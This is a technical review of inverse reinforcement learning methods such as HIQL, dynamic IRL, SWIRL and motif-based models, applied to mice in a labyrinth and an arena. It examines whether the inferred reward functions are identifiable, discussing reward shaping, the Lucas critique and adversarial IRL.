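At the junction before it, the mouse again chooses the three arms 80, 15 and 5 per cent of the time. The most popular arm leads to the final junction, whose best action is worth 1.48, and the other two lead to places worth nothing. With γ at 0.9, the future accounts for 1.33 of the popular arm's value. The three immediate rewards are 0.59, 0.25 and −0.85. The popular arm's immediate reward is now only 0.34 higher than the second arm's, compared with 1.67 at the final junction, because most of the preference comes from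 where the arm leads. If the mouse had chosen the popular arm about 65 per cent of the time and split the rest evenly, all three immediate rewards would have been zero.

The method can produce a reward concentrated at a distant destination when the turns along the route are as frequent as the destination's value predicts. Otherwise, the solver adds rewards to individual turns to make up the difference. The solver needs only the turn frequencies, a discount factor and a map of the maze, so it would also assign rewards to Rosenberg and colleagues' simulated walker, which had four turning biases and no goal.

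*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) performs the same kind of subtraction as a separate, final stage. Its model first learns weights that describe the policy, then subtracts the discounted future value to obtain a reward. This reward can be a useful summary, but it cannot improve the predictions because the policy is already complete when the reward is computed.

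### HIQL against dynamic IRL

HIQL's developers compared the two methods on 1,024 simulated trajectories in a 5 by 5 grid. The agent started in one corner and had two policies, "goal", which led to the opposite corner, and "abandon", which led back to the start. Whenever it ran into a barrier, it had a 30 per cent chance of switching between them. If the trial was still going at the eighth step, the agent had a 50 per cent chance of giving up. Its actions had their intended effect 90 per cent of the time.

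With two intentions, HIQL predicted held-out behaviour better than dynamic IRL and nearly as well as the true policies. Its average probability of "abandon" at each step was also close to the true value. Dynamic IRL overestimated that probability at the first barrier and underestimated it after the eighth step.

The researchers also measured how well each learned policy would do under the true rewards, using an error score (lower is better). HIQL scored 5.58 for "goal" and 6.39 for "abandon". Dynamic IRL, with its best smoothness setting, scored 2.97 for "goal" but did poorly on "abandon". Because this score tests the policies that follow from the inferred rewards, two quite different reward functions can get the same score if they lead to the same behaviour.

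The simulation favoured HIQL because the agent switched intentions abruptly, as HIQL assumes. The two methods also differ in more than their switching rule. When each had only one intention, and so could not switch, HIQL still predicted better than dynamic IRL. HIQL's developers think this is because solving linear equations avoids the approximation errors of dynamic IRL's gradual search. The form of the reward may also matter. Dynamic IRL gives a reward to each location, whereas HIQL gives one to each action in each location. In the labyrinth, which has 127 nodes and four actions, dynamic IRL therefore has 127 rewards per map and HIQL has 508 per intention. Rewards for each action can match any set of action frequencies at a junction, which is often impossible with rewards for each location.

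In the labyrinth, HIQL used the same 200 and 207 selected trajectories and held out 20 per cent of each set. Its predictions improved markedly as the number of intentions rose from one to four, while those of dynamic IRL barely changed. With more than one intention, HIQL also scored better than dynamic IRL on the criterion its developers used to choose two intentions. The researchers ran HIQL from ten starting points and kept the run with the best score on the test data, so its reported scores are somewhat optimistic. They conclude that abrupt switches probably describe the mice better than gradual change. They may be right, but differences in the solver and the reward could also explain HIQL's advantage.

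The researchers interpreted the intentions from plots of each policy and of where the mouse tended to be under it, so they could have given the same names to two policies in a model with no reward functions. They also suggest that the mice go home when they have obtained enough water, but these visits were too short for the mice to get more than one drop.

The "exploring" intention of the mice with free access to water is even harder to read as a goal. According to the fitted switching table, an exploring mouse was more likely to become "tired" at the next step than to go on exploring, so the intention lasts less than two one-second steps on average. It seems to describe the first moments of a visit, when the mouse moves in from the entrance.

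A third dataset shows that a reward function can capture something other than a desire. Nine thirsty mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water. After a mouse had chosen correctly on about 75 per cent of recent trials, the water moved to the other spout. HIQL's developers defined the state as the last three choices and their outcomes, and settled on three intentions partly because they were easy to interpret. Under "exploitation", mice returned to a spout that had given water and left one that had not, and they chose correctly 86 per cent of the time. Under "disengaged", they chose at random after an error (64 per cent correct). Under "exploration", they switched sides on every trial, regardless of the outcome (56 per cent correct).

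The "exploration" intention can produce this behaviour only if its inferred reward makes switching sides attractive in itself. But a mouse that wanted only water would also switch if it expected the water to have moved. So the three intentions may reflect one desire combined with three different expectations, or with three levels of attention.

### Fitting one mouse at a time

Before *Modeling Complex Animal Behavior with Latent State Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jha, Geadah and Pillow, 2024), Jha and Pillow had worked on dynamic IRL, and they report that its weights switched suddenly even though the model favoured gradual change. The 2024 model has discrete hidden states, each with one reward map, and a Markov chain that governs the switches. Like dynamic IRL, it assigns rewards only to locations and assumes that neighbouring locations have similar rewards.

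Jha and colleagues fitted this model separately to each of the ten thirsty mice, without needing to select similar visits. They used between 6,600 and 19,000 steps per mouse, after leaving out the first 20 minutes. Three maps were usually enough. Every mouse had one map with a high reward at the water port, and that map was active 30 to 40 per cent of the time. Jha and colleagues describe the other two as exploration maps. Five mice used both exploration maps regularly, and the other five mainly used one.

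A water map appeared independently in all ten animals, which is reassuring. The other states are less consistent with earlier results, since Dynamic IRL and HIQL had found a "home" or "tired" intention in the same mice and Jha and colleagues report none. The water state also covers more time than expected. Rosenberg and colleagues had classed only 16 per cent of these animals' time in the maze as going for water or leaving, and about 25 per cent late in the night, based on the shape of the path alone. The water state therefore probably includes many steps that they counted as exploring.

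Some of the exploration maps have their highest rewards in the corners or along one edge of the labyrinth, but mice can favour the edge largely because of their turning habits rather than because they find it attractive. Rosenberg and colleagues had found that exploring mice visited the outermost dead ends 2.2 times as often as the innermost ones. Their walker with four turning biases visited them 1.97 times as often, and it reproduced 51 per cent of the variation in how often mice with free access to water visited each dead end. The thirsty mice had nearly the same turning biases. A model that can use only location rewards will represent these habits as a reward at the edge.

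### SWIRL: location and memory

In all these models, the animal's location has no direct effect on when its intention changes. In HIQL, a mouse at the port is as likely to switch from "thirsty" to "tired" as one still on its way there. Ke and colleagues removed this restriction with switching IRL (SWIRL). In SWIRL, the probability of the next intention depends on both the current intention and the current location, so switches can be common at the port and rare elsewhere.

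SWIRL also lets the reward depend on where the animal has just been. A mouse may get a drink when it arrives at the port, but gets nothing for 90 seconds if it stays there. A reward that depended only on the current location would be the same in both cases. SWIRL therefore defines the state as a short list of recent locations, so that arriving at the port from the corridor and staying at the port can have different rewards. The list cannot grow very long because the number of states increases rapidly with its length. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, calculate that two nodes of history already turn the labyrinth's 127 states into 16,129.

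SWIRL is fitted much like HIQL, but it adjusts the rewards by gradient ascent instead of solving linear equations. Ke and colleagues compared four versions, with and without each of the two additions. The simplest version, I-1, corresponds to HIQL. They first tested all four in a simulated 5 by 5 grid, with 200 trajectories of 500 steps each. The simulated agent alternated between a home reward and a water reward. It received the water reward for arriving at the water square or leaving it, but not for staying there, and it usually changed intention after reaching the water or home.

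| Version | Next intention depends on | Reward depends on | Recovered the segments? | Recovered the rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-1 | present intention | present location | less accurately | no |
| I-2 | present intention | present and previous location | less accurately | no |
| S-1 | present intention and location | present location | yes | no |
| S-2 | present intention and location | present and previous location | yes | yes |

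All four versions predicted held-out behaviour better than IRL with a single reward function, but only S-2, the full model, recovered the true rewards accurately. S-1 reliably identified when the agent was heading for water and when it was heading home, but its reward functions were wrong. An analyst with real data would see the better predictions and sensible segments but would have no true reward to compare with the inferred one.

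The success of S-2 shows that the method can recover rewards when its assumptions exactly match the process that produced the data, as they did here. Ke and colleagues also scrambled part of the training data and found that performance stayed reasonable with up to 30 per cent of the states and actions out of place. This tests the method against noisy records, but not against an animal whose memory is longer than the model's or whose switches depend on something other than location.

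### SWIRL on the labyrinth mice

Ke and colleagues divided the thirsty mice's recordings into 238 trajectories of 500 steps, about 25 times as long as the visits used for dynamic IRL and HIQL. They fitted SWIRL to 80 per cent of these trajectories, and both additions improved the predictions on the rest. With three hidden states, S-2 produced a "water" map with a high reward at the port, a "home" map with a high reward at the central junction that leads to the exit, and an "explore" map with rewards nearly everywhere else.

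S-2's segments are easier to interpret than those of the simpler versions. In the example that Ke and colleagues show, its water segments consistently end near a visit to the port, and its home segments typically end with a visit to the central junction. The other three versions switched rapidly between intentions and produced some water segments in which the mouse never reached the port. The researchers gave SWIRL no information about where the port or the exit was, so where S-2's segments end is evidence that the model divides the night at meaningful points.

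The reward values are more ambiguous. Ke and colleagues scaled them to run from 0 to 1. In the explore state, the reward for a mouse already at the port was 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying, which fits a port that has just run dry. But the reward for reaching the port from elsewhere was 0.7, so even when "exploring", the mouse behaves as if the port were quite attractive. It may be checking whether the water is back, in which case thirst influences its behaviour in both states. A thirsty mouse should also leave an empty port if it has something better to do while it waits. The model represents leaving as rewarding in itself because it has no variable for whether the port is ready.

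Versions that remembered three or four locations predicted the mice's behaviour better still, although their segments hardly differed from those of S-2. Ke and colleagues suggest that a mouse relies on a longer history because it may not know the whole maze. Rosenberg and colleagues' policy-only models also worked best with a history of about four nodes. SWIRL's history-dependent rewards may therefore improve its predictions partly by describing how mice turn, which a policy with the same memory would also describe.

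A fourth hidden state mostly split "explore" into two states with similar maps. The researchers kept three for simplicity.

### When SWIRL reduces to an autoregressive model

Without its memory, SWIRL reduces to the AR-HMM of the previous section when each action fixes the next state. Ke and colleagues' argument for this starts from how SWIRL predicts the next location. In hidden state z, it adds up the ways of getting from location s to location s′:

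P(s′ | s, z) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) π_z(a | s),

where the sum runs over every action a. The first factor is the environment's response to the action, and the second is the policy for that hidden state. On an icy road, several actions could lead to the same place, and all of them would contribute. If each action leads to one particular next state, and different actions lead to different states, only one term remains. The probability of moving to s′ is then just the probability of choosing the action that leads there.

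Each hidden state then has a table of probabilities for what comes next, as in the AR-HMM. The AR-HMM estimates this table directly, by behaviour cloning, whereas SWIRL fits a reward function whose Boltzmann policy produces it. If switching in SWIRL depends on location, the corresponding model is a "recurrent" AR-HMM, where switching also depends on location.

Ke and colleagues compared the two approaches on a dataset where this equivalence holds. Mice wandered an empty arena with no food or water, and MoSeq had already divided their movements into syllables. The researchers kept the nine most frequent syllables and merged immediate repeats, which gave 159 trajectories of 300 syllables each. The state was the current syllable and the action was the choice of the next one, so every action determined the next state by definition.

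All four versions of SWIRL predicted held-out syllables better than both the ordinary and the recurrent AR-HMM. Ke and colleagues conclude that learning rewards helps to explain the behaviour and divide it into segments. The scores are a practical reason to prefer SWIRL on this dataset, but they do not show that the mice were pursuing rewards, because the reward functions did not let SWIRL make any predictions that an AR-HMM could not. S-1 and the recurrent AR-HMM both produce a nine-by-nine table of probabilities for each hidden state, and the AR-HMM can represent any table that S-1 can. If S-1 predicts new data better, the advantage must come from how the fitting procedure chooses among the possible tables. Deriving the tables from a reward and a planner may, for example, keep the probabilities from becoming too extreme or make it easier to avoid a poor solution. A different way of fitting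 the AR-HMM might make it predict as well as S-1.

The single-reward baseline was also weak, with a held-out score of −2.206. If this is an average natural log probability per step, as its size suggests, the baseline did slightly worse than guessing evenly among nine syllables, which would score −2.197. Beating it is therefore weak evidence that the mice had several intentions.

Memory did not help on this dataset, where S-1 predicted better than S-2. Ke and colleagues attribute this to the merging of repeated syllables, which made the time between entries uneven. The best model had five hidden states. Three were more common early in the recordings, and the other two, which gave high rewards for pausing, dominated later. This fits earlier findings that mice slow down during such sessions. However, describing the mice as rewarded for pausing may only be another way of saying that they paused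 more.

Dopamine measurements provide a check on the inferred rewards from outside the behavioural data. Ke and colleagues correlated the rewards in each hidden state with dopamine that the original experimenters had recorded in the dorsolateral striatum, and found correlations of 0.40, 0.04, 0.18, 0.48 and 0.27. The two highest suggest that some of the reward maps reflect something in the brain. But dopamine also affects how often a mouse uses a syllable, so a table of syllable frequencies might correlate with it too. Calculating the same correlations for the AR-HMM's probabilities would help to show whether the rewards contain information that those probabilities don't.

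The equivalence argument also applies to the labyrinth, where every turn leads to exactly one node. Ke and colleagues compared SWIRL there only with other models that have reward functions. Fitting an AR-HMM with the same memory to the same 238 trajectories could show whether the water, home and explore segments also appear in a model without reward functions.

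## What a reward adds to a fitted policy

Fitting an AR-HMM to the labyrinth recordings would show whether a model without rewards finds the same segments as SWIRL. HIQL has a separate reward for every action in every state, so it can produce any policy in which every action has some chance of occurring. The rewards therefore cannot make HIQL fit a mouse's turns better than a model that has only policies. They start to matter when someone uses the model to predict what the mouse would do in a different maze. But infinitely many reward functions fit the same turns, and they can lead to different predictions.

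### One policy, many reward functions

The question of whether behaviour reveals what an agent is optimising predates IRL, and Rudolf Kalman raised a version of it for control systems in 1964. A perfect maximiser's behaviour is consistent with many reward functions. If a mouse always takes the left arm of a maze, the reward for going left could be 1 or 1,000, with 0 for the other arms. A reward function that is the same everywhere also fits, because every action is then optimal.

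A Boltzmann agent reveals more, because the frequency of its mistakes shows how strongly it prefers one action to another. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) worked out what still can't be inferred about the reward. Their agent maximises its discounted reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, which makes its optimal policy a Boltzmann policy. The weight on the bonus acts as the noise scale, and I set it to 1 here.

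Take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Theorem 1 of the paper establishes that there is exactly one reward function for which π is the agent's best policy and v(s) is the value of being in state s:

f(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state).

The value of a state means everything the agent can expect to collect from there onwards, including the bonus. To see why the formula works, add the discounted value of the next state to f(s, a), which gives the long-run value of the action. The last term cancels, leaving

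Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s).

Within one state, v(s) is the same for every action, so it does not affect the choice between them. The Boltzmann formula converts the remaining term, log π, back into π.

The observed behaviour does not restrict v. The simplest choice is zero everywhere, which makes each reward the logarithm of how often the agent takes the action. The rewards at the final junction in the earlier HIQL example are then −0.22, −1.90 and −3.00, which are only the turn frequencies (80, 15 and 5 per cent) on a logarithmic scale. Any other v gives a different reward function but the same turn frequencies.

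Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find. The policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to 1. That leaves n degrees of freedom, one for each state. In the labyrinth, each of HIQL's intentions has 508 rewards, and a perfectly known policy would supply 381 numbers. Of the remaining 127 degrees of freedom, one is harmless, because adding the same constant to every reward never changes a choice. The other 126 can affect what the model predicts for a new maze.

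More data do not help recover the true rewards. Cao and colleagues showed this in a simulation with 10 states, 5 actions and randomly generated rewards. They gave the learning program the agent's exact policy and the exact transition probabilities, equivalent to unlimited observation of the agent, and ran it from six random starting points. The program found rewards that reproduced the policy almost perfectly, with errors on the order of one part in ten thousand, but both the rewards and the values of the states were wrong.

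### Reward shaping

Designers of learning agents sometimes add terms like those in v on purpose. A robot mouse rewarded only at the water port may wander for hours before it earns anything, so its designer can add rewards for progress towards the port, a technique called reward shaping. But if a step towards the port earns a point and a step away loses none, the robot can collect points for ever by stepping back and forth.

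Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this sort to the form of the extra reward, and identified a form that is safe. The designer chooses a "potential" Φ(s) for each state, such as a higher number for places nearer the port, and adds

γΦ(next state) − Φ(present state)

to the reward for each step. Over two steps, from s₀ through s₁ to s₂, the additions come to γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀) after discounting. The potential of s₁ has cancelled out. Over a long run only −Φ(s₀) remains, which is the same whatever the agent does, so the additions cannot change which behaviour is best. The robot that steps back and forth now pays for each step away from the port.

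Any two reward functions that Theorem 1 derives from the same policy differ by a shaping term, averaged over the possible next states. The potential is the difference between their choices of v. A designer can safely add a shaping term because it does not change the behaviour, but for the same reason an observer cannot infer the term from the behaviour.

The two results cover different situations. Ng and colleagues proved that shaping preserves the best policies in every environment, and that it is the only kind of addition guaranteed to do so when the designer knows nothing about the environment. In one known environment, other changes can also leave a perfect maximiser's behaviour the same, such as raising the reward for an action it always takes. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes the full set of changes that preserve the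 best policies. Raising the reward for that action would make a Boltzmann agent take it more often. For such an agent in one known environment, Theorem 1 implies that shaping terms account for all of the ambiguity.

Watching an animal learn may not resolve the ambiguity either. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, cites a 2003 result by Wiewiora that a learner can get the benefits of shaping without any extra reward if the potential is added to its initial estimates of long-run value. A mouse that finds it rewarding to approach the port might therefore learn in much the same way as one that starts out expecting good things there.

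### The same fit without rewards

Theorem 1 concerns a single policy, but it has a direct consequence for models with several hidden states. The argument in this part is derived from the theorem and is not a result from the theorem's paper or the HIQL paper.

A hidden-state model can represent each intention as a table of action probabilities, with no reward function. If an analyst replaces each table with one of the reward functions that produce it, and keeps the same starting probabilities and switching rule, the result is a model like HIQL. It gives every possible trajectory the same probability as before, including trajectories held out for testing. Conversely, every set of rewards in HIQL leads to a table of action probabilities, so the best possible fit is the same with or without rewards.

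The one small exception is an arm that a mouse never takes. A policy-only model can set that arm's probability to exactly zero, while a Boltzmann policy can only approach zero as the arm's reward becomes more negative. In practice, the fit can be as close as anyone likes.

HIQL's equations are not quite those of Cao and colleagues, so the theorem needs checking before it applies. In their equations, the value of the next state takes every action there into account. HIQL uses the value of the best action alone, as though the agent would make no more mistakes after the present step. Let m(s) be any number for each state, to serve as the value of the best action there, and set

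r(s, a) = log π(a | s) − log π(most frequent action | s) + m(s) − γ × (expected m of the next state).

Adding the discounted future value cancels the last term, as before. For the most frequent action, the two logarithms also cancel, so its long-run value is m(s), as HIQL requires. The other actions have long-run values lower by just enough to produce their observed frequencies. HIQL can therefore also match any positive policy, and it too leaves one number per state undetermined.

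In HIQL, the rewards contribute little to the fit. A policy-only model could stop after counting the actions assigned to each intention. HIQL converts the action frequencies into rewards, then converts the rewards back into a Boltzmann policy at the start of the next round. If the solver has converged, this policy's action probabilities equal the original frequencies.

HIQL's success at predicting the behaviour of the labyrinth mice is therefore evidence that they switched between persistent policies, but it cannot show that they switched between goals, because a model with the same policies and no rewards would predict equally well. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* compares HIQL with dynamic IRL, with a random policy and, for the mice that chose between two spouts, with a standard model of how animals learn from rewards, but not with a hidden-state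 model with free policies. In the two-spout task, such a model would need only one table per intention, giving the probability of choosing left after each of the 64 possible histories of three choices and outcomes.

The equivalence also affects how an analyst should penalise complexity. A criterion that penalises every parameter would count 508 rewards per intention for HIQL in the labyrinth and 381 probabilities per intention for its policy-only twin, although the two make identical predictions. The 127 extra rewards do not improve the fit, so HIQL should not be penalised for them.

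### What finite data and solvers change

Two programs can still produce different results when their models are equivalent. HIQL assigns each step to an intention by a random draw, whereas a policy-only program would normally count each step toward every intention in proportion to that intention's probability. A solver may stop before it converges. The version of HIQL used for the two-spout task learns by repeated small updates, so its rewards for rarely visited states may stay close to their starting values. Any of these details could make one program predict new data better than the other, but the difference would come from the fitting procedure.

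In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study a common form of IRL that looks for the reward function under which the demonstrator falls least short of the best possible policy. They prove that if each candidate reward function is the noise scale times the logarithm of a candidate policy, this search is equivalent to fitting one of those policies by maximum likelihood. The equivalence holds exactly on finite data. Every state then has value zero, as in the simplest case of Theorem 1.

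An analyst can also start with a set of candidate rewards and use maximum likelihood to choose among the policies those rewards produce. With unlimited data, this again gives the same answer as IRL. With finite data, it still does if each action has only one possible outcome, as in the labyrinth. If chance affects the outcomes, the two methods can disagree because the recorded transitions may have been lucky or unlucky.

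According to Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, the advantage of rewards is that an analyst can build in structure, for instance by requiring most rewards to be zero. This can improve predictions a good deal. If the only reward is at the water port, the map determines the best turn at every junction, including one the mouse has visited only once. An unrestricted table of probabilities would have to rely on that single visit. If the restricted model predicts better, that is some evidence that the mouse's turns are organised around the port. HIQL doesn't impose such a restriction, so its predictions cannot provide this kind of evidence.

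### When the buttons change

Reward functions that fit the same policy can lead to different predictions once the environment changes. For example, consider an environment with two rooms, A and B, a "stay" button that keeps the agent where it is, and a "go" button that moves it to the other room. The discount factor is 0.9. An analyst watches an agent that, in either room, chooses B on 80 per cent of its turns, by pressing "go" in A and "stay" in B.

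If v is zero in both rooms, the reward for each press is the logarithm of its frequency, which is −0.22 for the frequent presses and −1.61 for the rare ones. Adding 1.61 to every reward makes the numbers easier to read and doesn't change the agent's choices. Pressing "go" in A or "stay" in B is then worth 1.39, and the other two presses are worth 0. I will call an agent with these rewards the press agent. It is rewarded for pressing particular buttons in particular rooms, regardless of where it ends up.

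Now let v be 0 in A and 1.54 in B. The formula gives:

- "go" in A: −0.22 + 0 − 0.9 × 1.54 = −1.61
- "stay" in A: −1.61 + 0 − 0 = −1.61
- "stay" in B: −0.22 + 1.54 − 0.9 × 1.54 = −0.07
- "go" in B: −1.61 + 1.54 − 0 = −0.07

With the same 1.61 added, the immediate reward is now 0 in A and 1.54 in B, whichever button the agent presses. This is the place agent, which presses "go" in A to reach B, where the reward is higher.

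No recording of the original rooms can distinguish the two agents. But suppose someone rewires room A so that "go" keeps the agent there and "stay" moves it to B. Once both agents know about the change, the press agent still presses "go" in A 80 per cent of the time, while the place agent presses it only 20 per cent. The press agent now spends half its time in B, and the place agent still spends 80 per cent of its time there. A mixed agent, with v(B) at 0.77, is halfway between them and has some liking for both the buttons and the room.

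| Agent | "Go" in A | "Stay" in A | "Stay" in B | "Go" in B | Presses "go" in A before rewiring | Presses "go" in A after rewiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| Mixed | 0.69 | 0 | 1.46 | 0.77 | 80% | 43% |
| Place | 0 | 0 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 80% | 20% |

An IRL program that reports a single reward function needs a rule for choosing among these possibilities. The rule used earlier for HIQL's equations, that the rewards in each state average zero, gives 0.69 to "go" in A and "stay" in B, and −0.69 to the other two presses. These are the press agent's rewards, apart from a constant. The rule is convenient for solving the equations, but it is not based on any information about what the agent wants.

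The average-zero rule also affected the HIQL example with two successive junctions, where the popular arm's immediate reward at the first junction was 0.34 higher than the second arm's. That gap depends on the rule setting the value of the final junction's best action at 1.48. If that action were worth 0, the gap would be 1.67, and if it were worth 1.86, there would be no gap. The mouse's turns are the same in all three cases, so the data cannot show how much of its preference is for the turn itself and how much for what it leads to.

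### The Lucas critique

Economists met this problem well before IRL existed. In 1976, Robert Lucas criticised using statistical models of an economy to predict the effects of new government policies. The equations in such a model describe how people behave when making the best of the present rules. If the government changes the rules, people have reason to behave differently, and the old equations may no longer hold. For example, a shop that holds a sale every month may find that its customers buy little in the week before. A model fitted to its records would predict the same lull even after the shop stopped holding sales, when customers would no longer have a reason to wait.

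Cao and colleagues use the critique to explain why an analyst needs the rewards that the agent actually faces to predict what it will do in a changed environment. A reward function that only matches the observed behaviour isn't enough.

The press agent's inferred reward function fails this test. A cloned policy with no reward function would also predict that the agent keeps pressing "go" 80 per cent of the time after the rewiring. The inferred rewards only restate that policy, so they transfer to new situations no better than it does. Arora and Doshi argue in their survey that reward functions survive changes in the environment, but this holds only if the analyst has found the right reward function. If the experimenters moved the water port in the labyrinth, a reward for being at the port would lead a simulated mouse to the new location once it knew about the move, whereas rewards for the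 individual turns would lead it to the old one.

### Computing a reward after fitting the policy

Most IRL programs fit the policy and infer the reward together. Motif-based Continuous Dynamics (MCD), the method of *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, separates them, which makes each stage's contribution easier to see. A motif is a feature of state-action pairs that the program learns from where each action leads. In a maze, one motif might have a high value for several moves towards the same region. Each task, such as seeking water, has its own weights on the motifs. The weighted sum of the motifs is the long-run value of an action, and the Boltzmann formula turns these values into a policy.

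The program finds the weights by maximum likelihood, using only the recorded states and actions. The reward that it computes afterwards is

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (expected V of the next state), where V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, b).

For a Boltzmann policy with a noise scale of 1, Q(s, a) equals log π(a | s) + V(s). Substituting this gives the formula in Theorem 1, with V in place of v. The program calculates the reward entirely from the policy and the map, although the paper explains its two stages by saying that "policies describe how behavior evolves, while rewards capture why it evolves". Anything the reward adds to the policy comes from the assumptions that determine V.

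The main assumption is that the motifs reflect where actions lead. If the program learns them exactly and uses no more of them than it needs, two actions with the same consequences have the same motif values, and so the same reward. In the two-room example, the method would give 1.39 for arriving in B and nothing for arriving in A. Before the rewiring, this rewards the same presses that the press agent is rewarded for, "go" in A and "stay" in B. After the rewiring, arriving in B requires pressing "stay" in A, so an agent with these rewards presses "go" only 20 per cent of the time. A table of rewards for each action is therefore not enough to predict behaviour after the rewiring, because the analyst also has to decide whether the reward belongs to the press or to its result.

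The method can work well when the assumption suits the agent. The researchers tested it on a simulated agent in a 3 by 3 grid, with nine tasks that each rewarded moves towards a different square. The computed rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.96. With fewer than nine motifs, the program could not represent where every move led, and the reward maps became blurred and inaccurate.

For real mice, there are no true rewards to compare with. In the labyrinth, the researchers used SWIRL to divide the recordings into water-seeking, home-seeking and exploration, fitted a policy to each part, and computed the rewards. They compared these with the rewards SWIRL had inferred, which they treated as "effective ground truth" because the resulting policies closely matched the mice's behaviour. Theorem 1 weakens this justification, because many other reward functions would produce policies that match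 equally well.

The researchers also drew idealised maps by hand, with a single reward at the port for water-seeking, a single reward at home for home-seeking, and a small uniform reward for exploration. The motif method's rewards and SWIRL's each had a correlation of about 0.4 with these maps. Both methods put high rewards near the port and near home, which is reassuring, but both used the same division of the recordings. The researchers also based the idealised maps on their own view of what the mice wanted, so a correlation with the maps cannot independently confirm that view.

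A third method, IQ-Learn, used the same segments and produced reward maps that agreed less well with both SWIRL's maps and the idealised ones. The researchers conclude that their method captures the mouse's motivation more accurately. But IQ-Learn might fit nearly the same turns and infer different rewards because it resolves the ambiguity differently. Comparing the policies as well as the reward maps would help to tell these explanations apart. If the policies were nearly identical, the maps would differ only in the part of the reward that the mice's behaviour does not determine.

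For mice moving freely in an open arena, the researchers left out rewards and used only the policy weights. They did this because the mice's actions were continuous velocities, which makes the value of the next state hard to compute, and because they wanted to describe the structure of the movements. A small neural network used the weights to identify which of six behaviours, such as grooming or turning left, a human observer had recorded, and it was right for 96 per cent of video frames. Its accuracy would probably be lower on new recordings, because the test frames came from the same clips as the training frames and neighbouring frames look much alike. Even so, the analysis could describe and label the mice's behaviour without a reward function.

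## Restrictions that make a reward identifiable

A fitted Boltzmann policy determines the reward only up to one unknown number per state. An analyst can resolve this ambiguity by ruling out some reward functions beforehand or by observing the same agent under different conditions. Each method has its own requirements, several of which are hard to meet with mice in a single maze.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

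The simplest restriction is that the reward depends on where the agent is and not on what it does there. In the two-room example, this rules out the press agent and leaves the place agent.

Data can contradict this assumption. Suppose an agent in the two rooms moves from A to B with probability 0.8, but once in B it stays there with probability 0.6. If the reward depends only on the room, both buttons in a room earn the same immediate reward, and the agent can prefer one only because of where it leads. In each room, one button leads to A and the other to B. The gap in long-run value between the buttons is therefore γ × (v(B) − v(A)) in both rooms. With the noise scale at 1, the Boltzmann formula gives two figures for this gap:

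- from the choices in A, log(0.8/0.2) = log 4, or 1.39
- from the choices in B, log(0.6/0.4) = log 1.5, or 0.41

No pair of values satisfies both equations, so no state-only reward fits this agent. Changing the discount factor or the noise scale doesn't help.

Cao and colleagues prove that, in general, a state-only reward exists exactly when a single value function v satisfies all such equations. There are usually many more equations than unknowns. In the labyrinth, for example, four actions at each of 127 nodes give 381 equations for 126 differences in value.

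If the equations have no solution, Cao and colleagues suggest choosing the v that comes closest to solving them, which keeps the reward's dependence on actions small. In the two rooms, this sets the gap at 0.90 and leaves a reward of 0.49 for pressing "go" in either room. On this reading, the agent likes being in B and likes moving. A location-only model cannot represent effort, a liking for movement, or a habit of turning left.

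Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. The press agent passes because it chooses B 80 per cent of the time in both rooms, even though its rewards depend on its actions.

Even when a state-only reward fits, it may not be the only one. Cao and colleagues show that in environments where each action has one outcome, the reward is unique up to a constant if and only if all states are linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. Rooms A and B are linked because an agent in A can reach both in one step.

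The labyrinth fails this condition if the mouse has to move at every step. Its nodes lie on seven levels, and each move goes up or down one level, so the mouse alternates between odd and even levels whatever it chooses. A bonus at every even-level node would therefore never change which way it turns. If staying put counts as an action, the condition holds, because the mouse can then reach either an odd or an even level from the same node in one step.

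### What adversarial IRL promised

These conditions clarify an earlier claim. In 2018, Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine introduced adversarial IRL, which was meant to separate an agent's reward from the dynamics of its environment (the transition probabilities). The method trains a policy to imitate the demonstrations and a second network, the discriminator, to tell the imitations from the real thing. The discriminator scores each transition with a formula of a fixed form:

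f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The last two terms are a shaping term with potential h. If h captures everything about the future, g contains only the reward. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment with a simulated four-legged ant. When the researchers disabled two of its legs, a policy from an older adversarial method failed completely, but the ant learned a new crawling gait using the reward from adversarial IRL.

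The proof behind the method assumes that each action has one outcome, that the true reward depends only on the state, and that the analyst restricts g to depend only on the state too. If g can depend on actions, a change in h can offset a change in g, so the method can no longer separate the two.

Cao and colleagues also found that the 2018 paper was imprecise about the role of the choice of actions, and that its condition is too weak on some readings. For example, suppose an agent has only one action, which can lead to any state at random. All the states are linked, but the agent never makes a choice that could reveal its reward. In the corrected version, linked states are enough if each action has only one outcome. If chance affects the outcomes, each state also needs at least as many actions with independent effects as there are possible next states.

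### The same reward under two discount factors

Other methods allow the reward to depend on actions but require more varied observations. The press agent earns its reward immediately, so it chooses B 80 per cent of the time whatever its discount factor γ. The place agent earns its reward one step later, when it is in B, so its choices depend on γ. It chooses B 80 per cent of the time when γ is 0.9, but only 68 per cent when γ is 0.5. An analyst who sees the agent's behaviour under both discount factors can tell which of the two rewards it has.

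Cao and colleagues prove that two policies for the same reward identify it up to a constant if the two settings are "value-distinguishing", which roughly means that no shaping term, apart from a constant, leaves the policies in both settings unchanged. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) shows that when the settings differ only in their discount factor, the requirement is the same as for a unique state-only reward. A labyrinth in which the mouse can never stay put would therefore fail this requirement too.

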